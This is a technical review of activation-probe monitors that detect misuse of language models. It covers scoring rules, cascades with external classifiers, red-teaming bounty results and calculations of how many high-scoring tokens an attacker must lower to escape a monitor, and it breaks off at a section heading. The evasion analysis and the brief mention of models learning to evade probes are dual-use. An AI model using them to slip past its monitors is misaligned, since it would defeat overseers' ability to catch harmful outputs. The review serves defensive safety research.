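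When a probe weights tokens by its own scores, a token can receive a large weight by chance early in training, because the scores are still close to random. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that this amplifies early noise. Its method instead gives all positions equal weight while the predictions are similar, and shifts weight to the high-scoring ones only as the predictions spread out. To reduce the probe's reliance on vocabulary, the report's data also includes pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share words but differ in intent.

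### Averaging the eight highest windows

He and colleagues think that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' training still lets a single stretch dominate. They keep the 16-token windows but train the probe on the average of the $K$ highest window means:

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar s_t$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of the $K$ positions with the highest means, and $K$ is 8. The error measures how far $S$ is from the label of the exchange. Training therefore raises the eight highest window means together for a harmful exchange and lowers them for a harmless one. Raising $K$ from 4 to 8 improved detection, but 16 was worse, presumably because the average then included windows with little evidence.

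The rule is less demanding than it sounds because the windows can overlap, so the top eight can all come from one passage of 23 tokens. An isolated high-scoring token lifts all 16 windows that contain it by the same amount, so it raises the average of the top eight as much as it raises the highest window. A run of 16 high-scoring tokens raises that average by seven eighths as much as it raises the highest window. The method's benefit must therefore come partly from how it changes training, and not just from requiring high scores in separate parts of the text.

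The second part of the method is a penalty on uneven scores:

$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar s_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar s_t/2)$$

$V$ is a variance in which high-scoring windows count more, and $\mu$ is the mean of the window scores with the same weights. The complete training error is

$$L = \ell(y, S) + 0.01\,(1-y)\,V$$

The factor $1-y$ removes the penalty for harmful exchanges. In a harmless exchange, a spike is usually a reaction to a sensitive word, and the penalty trains the probe to flatten it. Uneven scores may be correct in a harmful exchange, because a person might make a harmful request, talk about something else and return to the details later. Penalising this unevenness would suppress the scores that distinguish the exchange from a harmless one.

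The team tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. For biology, they used two test sets. One combines 7,000 harmful exchanges from attacks on Anthropic's safeguards with 11,000 harmless chatbot conversations on general subjects. The other, Bio-Conv, contains biology conversations, only some of which violate Anthropic's policy. For chemistry, they combined 895 harmful exchanges about chemical weapons with harmless material that included university exam questions and ordinary chemistry queries.

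The table gives AUROCs, in percent, calculated on a logarithmic scale between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10% and averaged over the test sets in each field.

| Training method | Biology: Llama | Biology: Qwen3 | Biology: Gemma 2 | Chemistry: Llama | Chemistry: Qwen3 | Chemistry: Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention-weighted window | 56.50 | 55.23 | 73.20 | 70.11 | 68.03 | 72.41 |
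| Window means with softmax-weighted loss | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
| Eight highest, penalty on harmless texts | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 |
| Eight highest, penalty on all texts | – | – | – | 80.95 | 74.69 | 76.95 |

The first row is the windowed design that did well on long Gemini prompts, and the second is the main baseline, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' method. Averaging the eight highest windows accounts for most of the improvement. The variance penalty adds 2 to 3 points in biology but less than 1 in chemistry, where Llama's results varied by more than 2 points between training runs. Applying the penalty to harmful texts as well cancels its benefit or makes the probe slightly worse than with no penalty.

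In He and colleagues' main result, the full method caught 35.55% more harmful texts than the streaming baseline at a false-positive rate of 1%. The gain is relative, so if the baseline caught 60 of 100 harmful texts, the full method would catch about 81. The ordinary AUROC, which is a poor measure of performance at such low false-positive rates, rose much less, from 97.40% to 98.21% for Llama in biology.

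Most of the gain in biology came from Bio-Conv, where the harmless texts are also about biology. For Qwen3, the logarithmic score rose from 86.66% to 94.07% on the set with general harmless conversations, and from about 35% (calculated from the published averages) to 66.88% on Bio-Conv. One would expect this pattern if the method helps mainly by discounting technical vocabulary.

The Bio-Conv results also show that using more tokens is not enough by itself. With Gemma 2, a probe that averaged over every token scored only 26.12%. The softmax probe, which He and colleagues criticise for relying on a few tokens, scored 73.14%, just below their own method's 73.99%.

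The method had little advantage on general high-stakes texts, which averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the biological and chemical sets. It beat the baseline by 0.3 to 1.1 points and fell up to 1.4 points short of the best probe. But on one set of medical records, it scored 79.92% with Llama, while the baseline scored 86.22% and an attention probe 90.30%. The team attributes the weak results to short texts, which leave little room for sustained evidence, and to labels based on a loose definition of high stakes.

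### Whether sustained scores indicate intent

He and colleagues also tested the vocabulary problem. They took about 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model work each into innocent requests, such as crossword clues, corrections of typing errors and translations. A second model removed anything suspicious, which left 448 prompts. All the probes did worse on this set than on the usual ones. The new method's AUROC was higher than the baseline's by 1.53 points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3, and it ranked second among the methods on both. A fine-tuned external classifier also did worse on this set, so a monitor can depend on keywords even when it doesn't combine token scores.

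The new probe avoided some false positives but not others. When a novelist asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was too obvious a name for a fictional disease, the baseline flagged the request and the new probe did not. But most of the probes, including the new one, flagged players who wanted advice on spreading a virus in the computer game *Plague Inc.*, because the conversation stayed on that subject and the scores stayed high. As He and colleagues acknowledge, technical terms in long professional discussions can also produce steady scores that resemble those of malicious planning. Requiring more evidence removes errors caused by a single word, but it doesn't help if the scores measure topic, because a longer conversation on that topic produces more high scores.

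### What a longer peak costs

Defenders of peak-based rules can reply that these gains are mostly reductions in false alarms. At a fixed false-positive rate, the harmless texts determine the threshold. When fewer of them score high, the threshold can fall, and the monitor catches more harmful texts even if the harmful texts' scores haven't changed. This improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a text whose harmful part is very short. The biological and chemical exchanges are long, and many contain detailed answers, so they are unlikely to test this case.

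*NExT-Guard* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that specific keywords or short phrases often trigger a safety risk, so it takes the maximum over tokens when looking for features that distinguish unsafe text. If that premise holds for a given kind of harm, smoothing removes some of the signal along with the noise.

In use, He and colleagues' probe applies an exponential moving average to the window means, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest value. They tried weights up to 0.7 and found that detection got steadily worse as higher weights shortened the average's memory. In the worked example from the first section, where ordinary tokens score −2, an isolated token at +8 raises this smoothed score to only about −1.5, well below the threshold of 0. Five such tokens in a row raise it to about +0.4, just enough for an alarm, and a 50-token passage brings it close to +8. So the rule can catch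 a text with a single harmful passage, but it would miss one decisive word unless the words around it also scored high.

Waiting for a second token also delays detection when the monitor checks a response as the model writes it. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares its own monitor, which flags a response after a single token above the threshold, with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate safety model that requires two unsafe tokens in a row. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the single-token monitor caught 83.6% of unsafe responses with a typical delay of 5 tokens, and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% with a typical delay of 7. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the delays were about 8 and 17 tokens, respectively. The systems differ in other ways, so the two-token requirement may explain only part of the difference in delay.

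A probe can also take context into account before it scores a token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token, so each score depends on the conversation so far. The highest token score in a chunk of text, such as one request or one action, determines whether the probe flags that chunk.

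The team kept the softmax-weighted loss but applied it within chunks, each with its own label. They also compared six probe designs, with and without smoothing over four tokens. Four of the six, including the one they chose, did better on the validation data without smoothing. The chosen probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold that flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. A probe with no memory caught 83.3% at a similar false-positive rate, which suggests that earlier context helps.

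Memory made little difference to false alarms on a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. The chosen probe flagged 0.56% of the sessions and the probe without memory flagged 0.65%, even though a single token could trigger either one. Alfano and colleagues had more than a million labelled chunks to train on, with harmless passages marked as harmless even inside harmful conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had only one label for each exchange, and smoothing may matter more when the labels don't show where the harm is. The Beam experiments tested windows of at most four tokens, so they don't show whether a 16-token window would have done better.

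## The case for combining a probe with other monitors

Better aggregation rules and better training data are both meant to make one probe reliable enough to decide alone. Some developers have given up on that aim and instead combine monitors that fail on different texts, because they expect attackers to find texts that defeat any aggregation rule. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues assume that no defence is perfectly robust. Kramár and colleagues concede that their new probe designs do little against attackers who adapt to them.

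Two common ways to combine monitors are ensembles and cascades. An ensemble runs several monitors on the same text and combines their scores, mainly to reduce errors. A cascade runs a cheap monitor on every text and passes only some texts to a more expensive one, mainly to save money.

### Why the errors have to differ

A second monitor is worth little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless texts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while harmful texts average 3 with the same spread. A threshold of about 2.33 flags 1% of harmless texts and misses 25% of harmful ones. Now add a second monitor of the same quality and average the two scores. The means stay at 0 and 3, but the standard deviation of the averaged score becomes

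$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two monitors' scores. It is 1 if the scores always rise and fall together and 0 if they vary independently.

| Correlation | Standard deviation | Threshold for 1% false positives | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 2.27 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 2.01 | 13% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.64 | 3% |

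At a correlation of 0.9, the second monitor removes only about a tenth of the misses. At 0, it removes almost nine tenths.

The correlation here is between two monitors' scores on texts of the same kind, either all harmful or all harmless. In a mixed collection, the scores of any two decent monitors correlate strongly because both score harmful texts higher, which is no reason for concern.

Combining monitors helps less against an attacker who can try many prompts. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful texts and their misses are independent, both miss the same text only 1% of the time, but the attacker needs just one prompt that falls in that 1%. Weakly correlated errors make such prompts rarer, which makes an attack harder but still possible.

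### Pairing a probe with a classifier that reads the text

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested this on the roughly 7,000 recorded attack exchanges they had used to compare training methods. They used three monitors: the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a small external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small one about a third of that size. They set all three to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.

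On its own, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, which was better than the extra-small classifier and nearly as good as the small one, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The team then paired the monitors by taking a weighted average of their scores. The probe and the small classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though running both takes more compute.

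The correlations fit this result. The probe's ranking of the exchanges agreed less with the small classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all three monitors learned from similar data. The probe also learned from scores that another external classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, had assigned to the training exchanges, which might have led it to copy that classifier's mistakes.

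The difference may arise because the monitors use different inputs. An external classifier has to interpret the text from scratch, and it may misinterpret text that the guarded model interprets correctly. A linear probe uses what the guarded model has already computed, but can classify it only crudely. Several probes on the same model would not differ in this way.

The rank correlation summarises agreement over the whole range of scores, but a verdict changes only when the monitors disagree near the threshold. The team also measured the correlation only on attempted attacks, so it doesn't show whether the monitors raise false alarms on the same harmless texts. They chose each pair's weights to minimise successful attacks on the same exchanges they used to report the result, which makes every pair look better than it would on new exchanges. This probably matters little for the probe and the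 small classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

### Anthropic's production system

Running the small classifier on every exchange would be expensive, so Anthropic's production system puts the ensemble inside a cascade. The probe reads every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its response. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

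$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This final score determines whether the system refuses. If the refusal threshold were 0, a classifier score of −5 would prevent a refusal for any probe score below about +4.1. A crossword clue that names a toxin might still trigger the probe, but this would usually lead to a second reading instead of a refusal. The complaint that peak-based monitors react to vocabulary therefore matters much less.

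Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the refusal rate was 0.05%, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges, so the probe would be unusable if it refused everything it escalates.

The cascade saves compute because its first stage needs so little. An earlier version used an external classifier as the first stage, which took about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of exchanges. Its total compute was therefore about 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second stage on every exchange, and the first stage accounted for 77% of this. A probe needs almost no compute, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth as much. This agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that the team reports.

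### What the red-teaming tested

Anthropic also paid outside participants rewards of up to $35,000 for breaking its systems. They had to find a prompting strategy that produced detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

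| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
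| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No strategy produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

The production system clearly uses less compute than the previous cascade of two external classifiers, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is more robust. If both systems were equally vulnerable per attempt, we would expect 1.7 discoveries of vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on the production system. Assuming discoveries are independent, the chance of seeing one or none would be 48%. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%.

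The systems also guarded different Claude models, and for the last two campaigns Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the later campaigns harder tests, so the table may understate how good the newer systems are. But paid participants are not the strongest possible opponents. No participant in the reward programme found a strategy that worked on all the questions against the cascade of two external classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

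The campaign tested the whole production system, including the guarded model, the probe, the classifier and both thresholds. An attacker who lowered the probe's score slightly, but not below the first threshold, would still have faced the classifier. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could lower the probe's peak scores. The 1.4% figure measures the probe alone, but on a fixed set of attacks that could not adapt to it.

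Combined monitors can also fail together for reasons that comparing their scores would not reveal. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as effective attacks. A bug that keeps text from reaching any of the monitors defeats all of them.

### Two thresholds for Gemini

Google's experiments used a different kind of cascade. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases in both directions and asked a language model about the rest. With a probe score $S$ and two thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the verdict is

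$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases}\text{harmless} & S \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \tau_1 < S < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & S \ge \tau_2\end{cases}$$

Unlike Anthropic's system, which always gives a high probe score a second reading, the two-threshold system treats a sufficiently high score as final. When it defers a score to the language model, the model's verdict replaces the probe's instead of being averaged with it. A simpler version would defer every score within a fixed distance of a single threshold. Using two thresholds allows a wider margin on one side, which is useful when false alarms and misses are not equally harmful.

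The probe, which used the windowed attention design from the long-prompt experiments, had an error of 2.64% on the team's weighted measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the same texts, had an error of 2.04%. A cascade that sent 8% of the texts to Flash had a lower error than either alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash.

The two monitors had different weaknesses:

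| Type of text | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Legitimate security questions | Flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |

Flash was better at detecting attacks that build up over a conversation, while the probe flagged legitimate security work less often. They missed short attacks at the same rate, but that doesn't show whether they missed the same ones.

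Deferring more texts to Flash reduced the error only up to a point. Beyond that, the error rose again, presumably because Flash was replacing the probe's correct classifications with wrong ones. Combining the probe with Flash worked better than combining it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the team ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning.

These differences are uncertain because the error bars are wide, and those for most of the cascades overlap. The team also drew its conclusions about the best operating points from the test data, which it considers acceptable because it varied only one quantity.

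*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), which compares the Anthropic and Google systems, points out that both address misuse by people. Neither deals with a model that has learned to evade the probe during training.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's internal traffic for misaligned models and unauthorised actions by AI agents. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, Layer 2 is an investigative agent, and Layer 3 is an automated investigation. A human then responds, ideally before an incident escalates.

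According to *Rogue AI Agents*, a forum post about monitoring, OpenAI's activation classifiers examine every token a model generates and escalate concerning signals for deeper investigation. As in Anthropic's system, the monitor that uses the least compute runs on everything.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that misalignment monitoring similar to the company's internal system now covers all external use of the model that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. The company combines trained refusals, classifiers and analysis of past activity to counter cyber abuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company introduced activation classifiers to these defences with GPT-5.6.

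Some safeguards don't depend on monitor scores. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes "defense in depth" that includes running models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with restricted access. A sandbox can limit the damage from an action that every monitor missed, if the sandbox itself isn't breached.

### Texts that never reach the second monitor

The main objection to a cascade is that its first stage decides what the later stages can see. Suppose that a share $m_1$ of harmful texts scores below the first threshold, and that the second stage misses a share $m_2$ of those it receives. The cascade then misses

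$$m = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2$$

The cascade's miss rate can never be less than the probe's miss rate, $m_1$, however good the second stage is. If an opponent can lower the probe's few high scores far enough, the classifier never reads the text, so the cascade still depends on those scores.

One argument for combining a probe with other monitors is that a harmful exchange's score must fall much further to escape the probe than it would if the probe decided alone. Anthropic's first-stage probe escalates 5.5% of ordinary traffic, while a probe that issued refusals by itself would have to flag only about 0.05% to match the system's refusal rate. If scores for ordinary exchanges were normally distributed, these thresholds would lie 1.6 and 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. If scores for harmful exchanges were also normally distributed, with the same spread but an average 4 standard deviations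 above that mean, a probe deciding alone would miss 24% of them, while a first-stage probe would fail to escalate only 0.8%.

The recorded attacks give this answer limited support. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' tests, a cascade of the probe and the small classifier stopped more attacks than the small classifier alone reading every text, and used about a hundredth of the compute. The benefit of combining the scores must therefore have outweighed the loss from texts that the probe did not pass on. But these attacks did not target the probe, and an adaptive attacker would try to produce texts that the probe does not pass on.

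There are three obvious ways to reduce this weakness. The table compares their costs, starting from Anthropic's escalation rate.

| Arrangement | Exchanges the classifier reads | When the classifier reads a harmful text with a low probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 5.5% | Never |
| Cascade with a lower first threshold | 20% | If its score is in the top fifth of traffic |
| Cascade with a 1% random sample of the rest | 6.4% | 1% of the time |
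| Probe and classifier in parallel | 100% | Always |

Running both monitors in parallel removes the gap, but the classifier then has to read 18 times as many exchanges. This takes much more compute but is still feasible. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the system would use between 50 and 65 units of compute on the red-teaming table's scale, compared with 100 for Anthropic's older system.

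Parallel monitors also need a suitable rule for combining their scores. With Anthropic's weights and a refusal threshold of 0, a probe score of −5 would prevent a refusal unless the classifier scored at least about +6.1, so an attacker who could push the probe's score far down would still benefit. The operator could instead let either monitor raise the alarm alone, but two monitors that each flag 0.05% of harmless traffic would then together flag up to 0.1%, unless the operator raised both thresholds and accepted more misses.

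Lowering the first threshold is a cheaper option. In the example with normal distributions, escalating 20% of exchanges instead of 5.5% would cost 3.6 times as much but reduce the share of harmful exchanges that the probe fails to escalate from 0.8% to about 0.08%. The gain is smaller against an adaptive attacker, who has to lower the score by only another 0.8 standard deviations to avoid escalation.

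A first stage can also look for a topic instead of an attack. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a quick filter that checks only whether a text concerns biology and leaves the harder judgement to a second classifier. Schwarz's finding that topic affects probe scores more than intent does is less of a problem here, because a false alarm only uses extra computation. To get past such a filter, an attacker would have to disguise the topic. But the filter also sends harmless biology text, such as students' homework, to the second classifier, so the extra computation depends on how much of the traffic is about biology.

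Random sampling adds the least computation, but it detects attacks after the fact rather than blocking them. If an attacker used the same successful method in 300 exchanges, a 1% sample would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If the classifier recognised the text as harmful, the operator could then trace the method and retrain the probe. OpenAI lists audits of its current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitoring, and such audits can find what the probes missed only if they include traffic that the probes did not escalate.

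Sampling is much weaker against rare events. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day, and ten of them are harmful texts that the probe missed. If the service sampled 1% of exchanges, it would find one of these texts about every ten days. Someone who needed only one answer would escape the sample 99% of the time.

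## How many tokens must change before the verdict changes

The three views differ first on how many high-scoring tokens it should take to trigger an alarm. Supporters of peak-based monitors want one to be enough, so that the alarm still goes off if every other peak is lost. Their critics want to require several, and people who combine monitors care less about the number.

### Counting the decisive tokens

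In the 1,000-token example from the first section, five tokens score +8, the other 995 score −2, and the threshold is 0. Suppose each of the five can only stay at +8 or fall to −2. If the monitor uses the maximum token score, even one token at +8 keeps the overall score at +8, so all five must fall before the alarm stops.

An average of the eight highest token scores is a simple relative of the rule that He and colleagues use in training, which averages windows instead of tokens. With $k$ peaks left, it gives

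$$S = \frac{8k - 2(8-k)}{8} = \frac{10k - 16}{8}$$

The score is +4.25 with five peaks, +0.5 with two and −0.75 with one, so four of the five peaks must fall before the verdict changes. If the peaks are adjacent, the highest ten-token window mean is $k - 2$, where $k$ is the number of peaks left. With two left, this mean is exactly 0, which does not exceed the threshold, so three falls are enough.

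If one token in a harmless text has a false spike of +8, the maximum is +8 and triggers an alarm. The average of the eight highest tokens is −0.75 and the best window mean is −1, so neither of those rules triggers one. The table extends the count to He and colleagues' actual rules. For the three window rules, the spikes must be next to each other.

| Rule | Peaks that must fall to stop the alarm | False spikes that trigger an alarm |
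|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the eight highest tokens | 4 | 2 |
| Highest ten-token window mean | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the eight highest 16-token windows (He and colleagues, training) | 2 | 4 |
| Moving average of 16-token windows, weight 0.1 (He and colleagues, in use) | 1 | 5 |

The two numbers in each row add up to six. If a rule needs $r$ high-scoring tokens and the text has $n$ peaks, then $n - r + 1$ of those peaks must fall to stop the alarm, while $r$ false spikes are enough to trigger one. Changing the rule moves a monitor to a different row but can't improve both numbers. A better probe can improve both, by giving harmful texts more peaks or harmless texts fewer.

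The threshold also affects how many tokens must change before the verdict changes. At a threshold of −1, the average of the eight highest token scores would behave exactly like the maximum in this example. One remaining high-scoring token would keep the alarm on, and one falsely high score would trigger it.

Requiring more tokens reduces robustness less when the harmful passage is longer. With 50 adjacent peaks, the first three rules in the table stop raising the alarm only after 50, 49 and 40 peaks have fallen, respectively. The dispute over which rule to use is therefore mostly about very short harmful passages.

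*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines a similar measure for hypothesis tests. A test's breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that must change to reverse its decision, with separate versions for undoing a rejection and for causing one. If an alarm counts as a rejection, the share of tokens that must change to undo the alarm in the example is 0.5% under the maximum, 0.4% under the eight-token average and 0.3% under the window mean.

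But their definition lets a changed observation take any value, which changes some of the counts. A single false spike above +14 would trigger the eight-token average, and one above +18 would trigger the window mean. One extremely low score in the middle of the five adjacent peaks would also stop the window alarm, because any window that avoids it contains at most two peaks. The maximum and the eight-token average exclude low scores, so stopping their alarms still requires lowering five and four peaks, respectively. Limiting each token score to a fixed range before averaging, here −2 to +8, restores the counts in the table.

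### The same trade-off on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues scored the same kinds of probe once with attention-weighted windows and once with the maximum for each head. Their results show the trade-off on real prompts.

| Probe design and scoring rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
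| 10 heads, windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| 10 heads, maximum | 1.73% | 1.85% | 22.01% | 11.48% |
| 20 heads, windows | 5.19% | 1.0% | 32.05% | 6.56% |
| 20 heads, maximum | 0.0% | 6.53% | 15.44% | 24.59% |

Taking the maximum reduced misses in every comparison. It also increased false alarms, several-fold with 20 heads but only slightly with 10. The team set each version's threshold separately, so the differences reflect both the rule and the threshold. The results don't show how many high-scoring tokens each text had, or how many of those scores would have to fall for the verdict to change.

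### Independent falls and shared falls

A rule that still flags a text after four of its five peaks fall is useful only if the fifth often stays high when the others fall. If each peak falls independently with probability 0.5, the maximum misses the text only when all five fall, which has probability $0.5^5$, or 3.1%. The average of the eight highest tokens misses it when at least four fall (18.75%), and the window mean misses it when at least three fall (50%).

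If all five peaks always fall together, each rule misses the text 50% of the time. The maximum's large advantage disappears, although the number of peaks and each peak's chance of falling are unchanged.

Real peaks probably lie somewhere in between. In a simple model, all the peaks share one fate with probability $c$ and otherwise fall independently. The correlation between any two falls is then $c$, and the maximum misses the text with probability

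$$0.5\,c + 0.5^n(1-c)$$

| Correlation | Maximum | Average of the eight highest tokens | Highest ten-token window mean | Maximum, with 20 peaks instead of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 18.75% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 26.6% | 34.4% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In this model, correlation affects the maximum's miss rate more than the number of peaks does. At a correlation of 0.2, increasing the number of peaks from five to 20 lowers the miss rate only from 12.5% to 10%, and adding more peaks cannot bring it below 10%. Removing the correlation would lower it to 3.1% with just five peaks.

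This problem also occurs in safety systems with backup parts. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe several failures from one shared cause as a threat to redundancy. For example, five pumps on one power supply are little safer than one pump if most failures come from the power supply.

The window mean's miss rate is 50% for both independent and shared falls only because each peak has a 50% chance of falling. If each peak falls 10% of the time, the window mean misses 0.9% of texts when the falls are independent and 10% when they are shared, while the maximum misses 0.001% and 10%. If each peak falls 90% of the time, the window mean does slightly better with shared falls, missing 90% of texts instead of 99%.

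Correlation between spikes also affects false alarms. Suppose a harmless text contains five technical terms close together, each with a 5% chance of producing a false spike. If the spikes are independent, the maximum raises a false alarm 23% of the time, the eight-token average 2.3% and the window mean 0.1%. If the terms all spike together or not at all, every rule raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Critics of peak-based rules therefore also rely on spikes being independent. Requiring three high tokens helps only if false spikes usually occur alone, which they did not in the *Plague Inc.* requests.

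### Why peaks may move together

A linear probe applies the same weights $w$ at every token. If the activation of token $t$ changes by $\Delta x_t$, its score changes by

$$\Delta s_t = w \cdot \Delta x_t$$

A change that adds the same vector to the activations of all five peaks therefore moves all five scores by the same amount. In the example, the alarm stops when these scores drop by 8 points if the monitor uses the maximum, 6.8 if it uses the eight-token average and 6 if it uses the window mean. The rules differ much less here than when peaks fall one at a time. Reading more layers does not change this by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a probe that reads every layer, but it combines them in one weighted sum, so each token still gets one score rather than separate scores from different layers.

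How much a change affects several peaks in the monitor's score at once depends on the kind of change. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), an ordinary typing error strongly shifts the activation at the altered token, and the effect decays rapidly over the following tokens. Such a local change could lower one peak without affecting a distant one.

Changing the context can shift many related scores along one direction at once. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then placed the same questions after various conversations. For questions on a conversation's own topic, false answers as a group scored as more factual than true ones, while scores for general science questions mostly held steady. The experiment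 concerned factuality and compared separate questions rather than tokens within one text. But the peaks in a harmful passage usually concern one topic, so a change of context might shift them together too.

*Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) finds that adjacent tokens have more similar scores than distant ones, which is another reason neighbouring peaks may move together. Those scores detect machine-written text, so the result may not carry over exactly to probes for harm. If it does, five adjacent peaks provide less independent evidence than five scattered ones, and a window mean, which needs its peaks close together, relies on the most closely linked ones.

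Attention may also connect peaks that are far apart. According to Goldberg and colleagues, each token's score grows from one layer to the next by $\lambda$ times an attention-weighted average of all the scores at the earlier layer. Suppose the example's scores are those of the earlier layer, and the five peaks receive half of the attention. Each peak then gains $3\lambda$. If one peak falls and the individual attention strengths stay the same, the others are weaker too, because they gain only about $2.4\lambda$ each. If only one peak remains, it loses about $0.3\lambda$. In a model that reads from left to right, earlier tokens affect later ones but not the reverse, so losing a peak can weaken only the peaks that come after it.

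The correlation is still imperfect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* points out that activations at different positions differ in average and spread, so one direction may not respond equally at every position.

### What would make them more independent

A monitor can use several directions to detect harm, as MultiMax does with its heads. But the heads all share one small neural network, so disrupting its output can affect every head. Because MultiMax sums the heads' maximum scores, a large drop in one head can also cancel a high score in another.

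Probes on different layers are another option, but the choice of layers matters. In Lampinen et al.'s experiments, the shift appeared about a third of the way through the model and stayed similar through the later layers, so a second probe a few layers later would probably have shifted with the first. A probe could also read a different part of a layer. He et al. found that the outputs of a layer's attention or feedforward component often worked better than the running total that most probes read. In chemistry, using the feedforward outputs improved the logarithmic score by 6.6 to 12 points. However, they compared only accuracy and did not test whether probes on different components fail on the same texts.

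Training probes on different examples can produce quite different directions. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained ten toxicity probes on separate samples of 500 texts. The probes had low cosine similarity, a measure on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For two probes $w_1$ and $w_2$, the correlation between their score changes is

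$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary from one version of a text to another. If they varied equally in all directions, $\rho$ would equal the cosine similarity. At a correlation of 0.25, for example, averaging ten probes would reduce random variation about as much as averaging three independent ones. But if most changes lie along a few directions that all the probes detect, $\rho$ could be close to 1 even when the cosine similarity is low. Wehner and Fritz themselves found little practical benefit from the diversity when they trained a model against the probes.

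Each extra probe that can raise the alarm alone adds its own false alarms, as with any monitors that run in parallel. An external classifier may be more independent than another probe, because it doesn't use the guarded model's activations.

### Measuring whether peaks fall together

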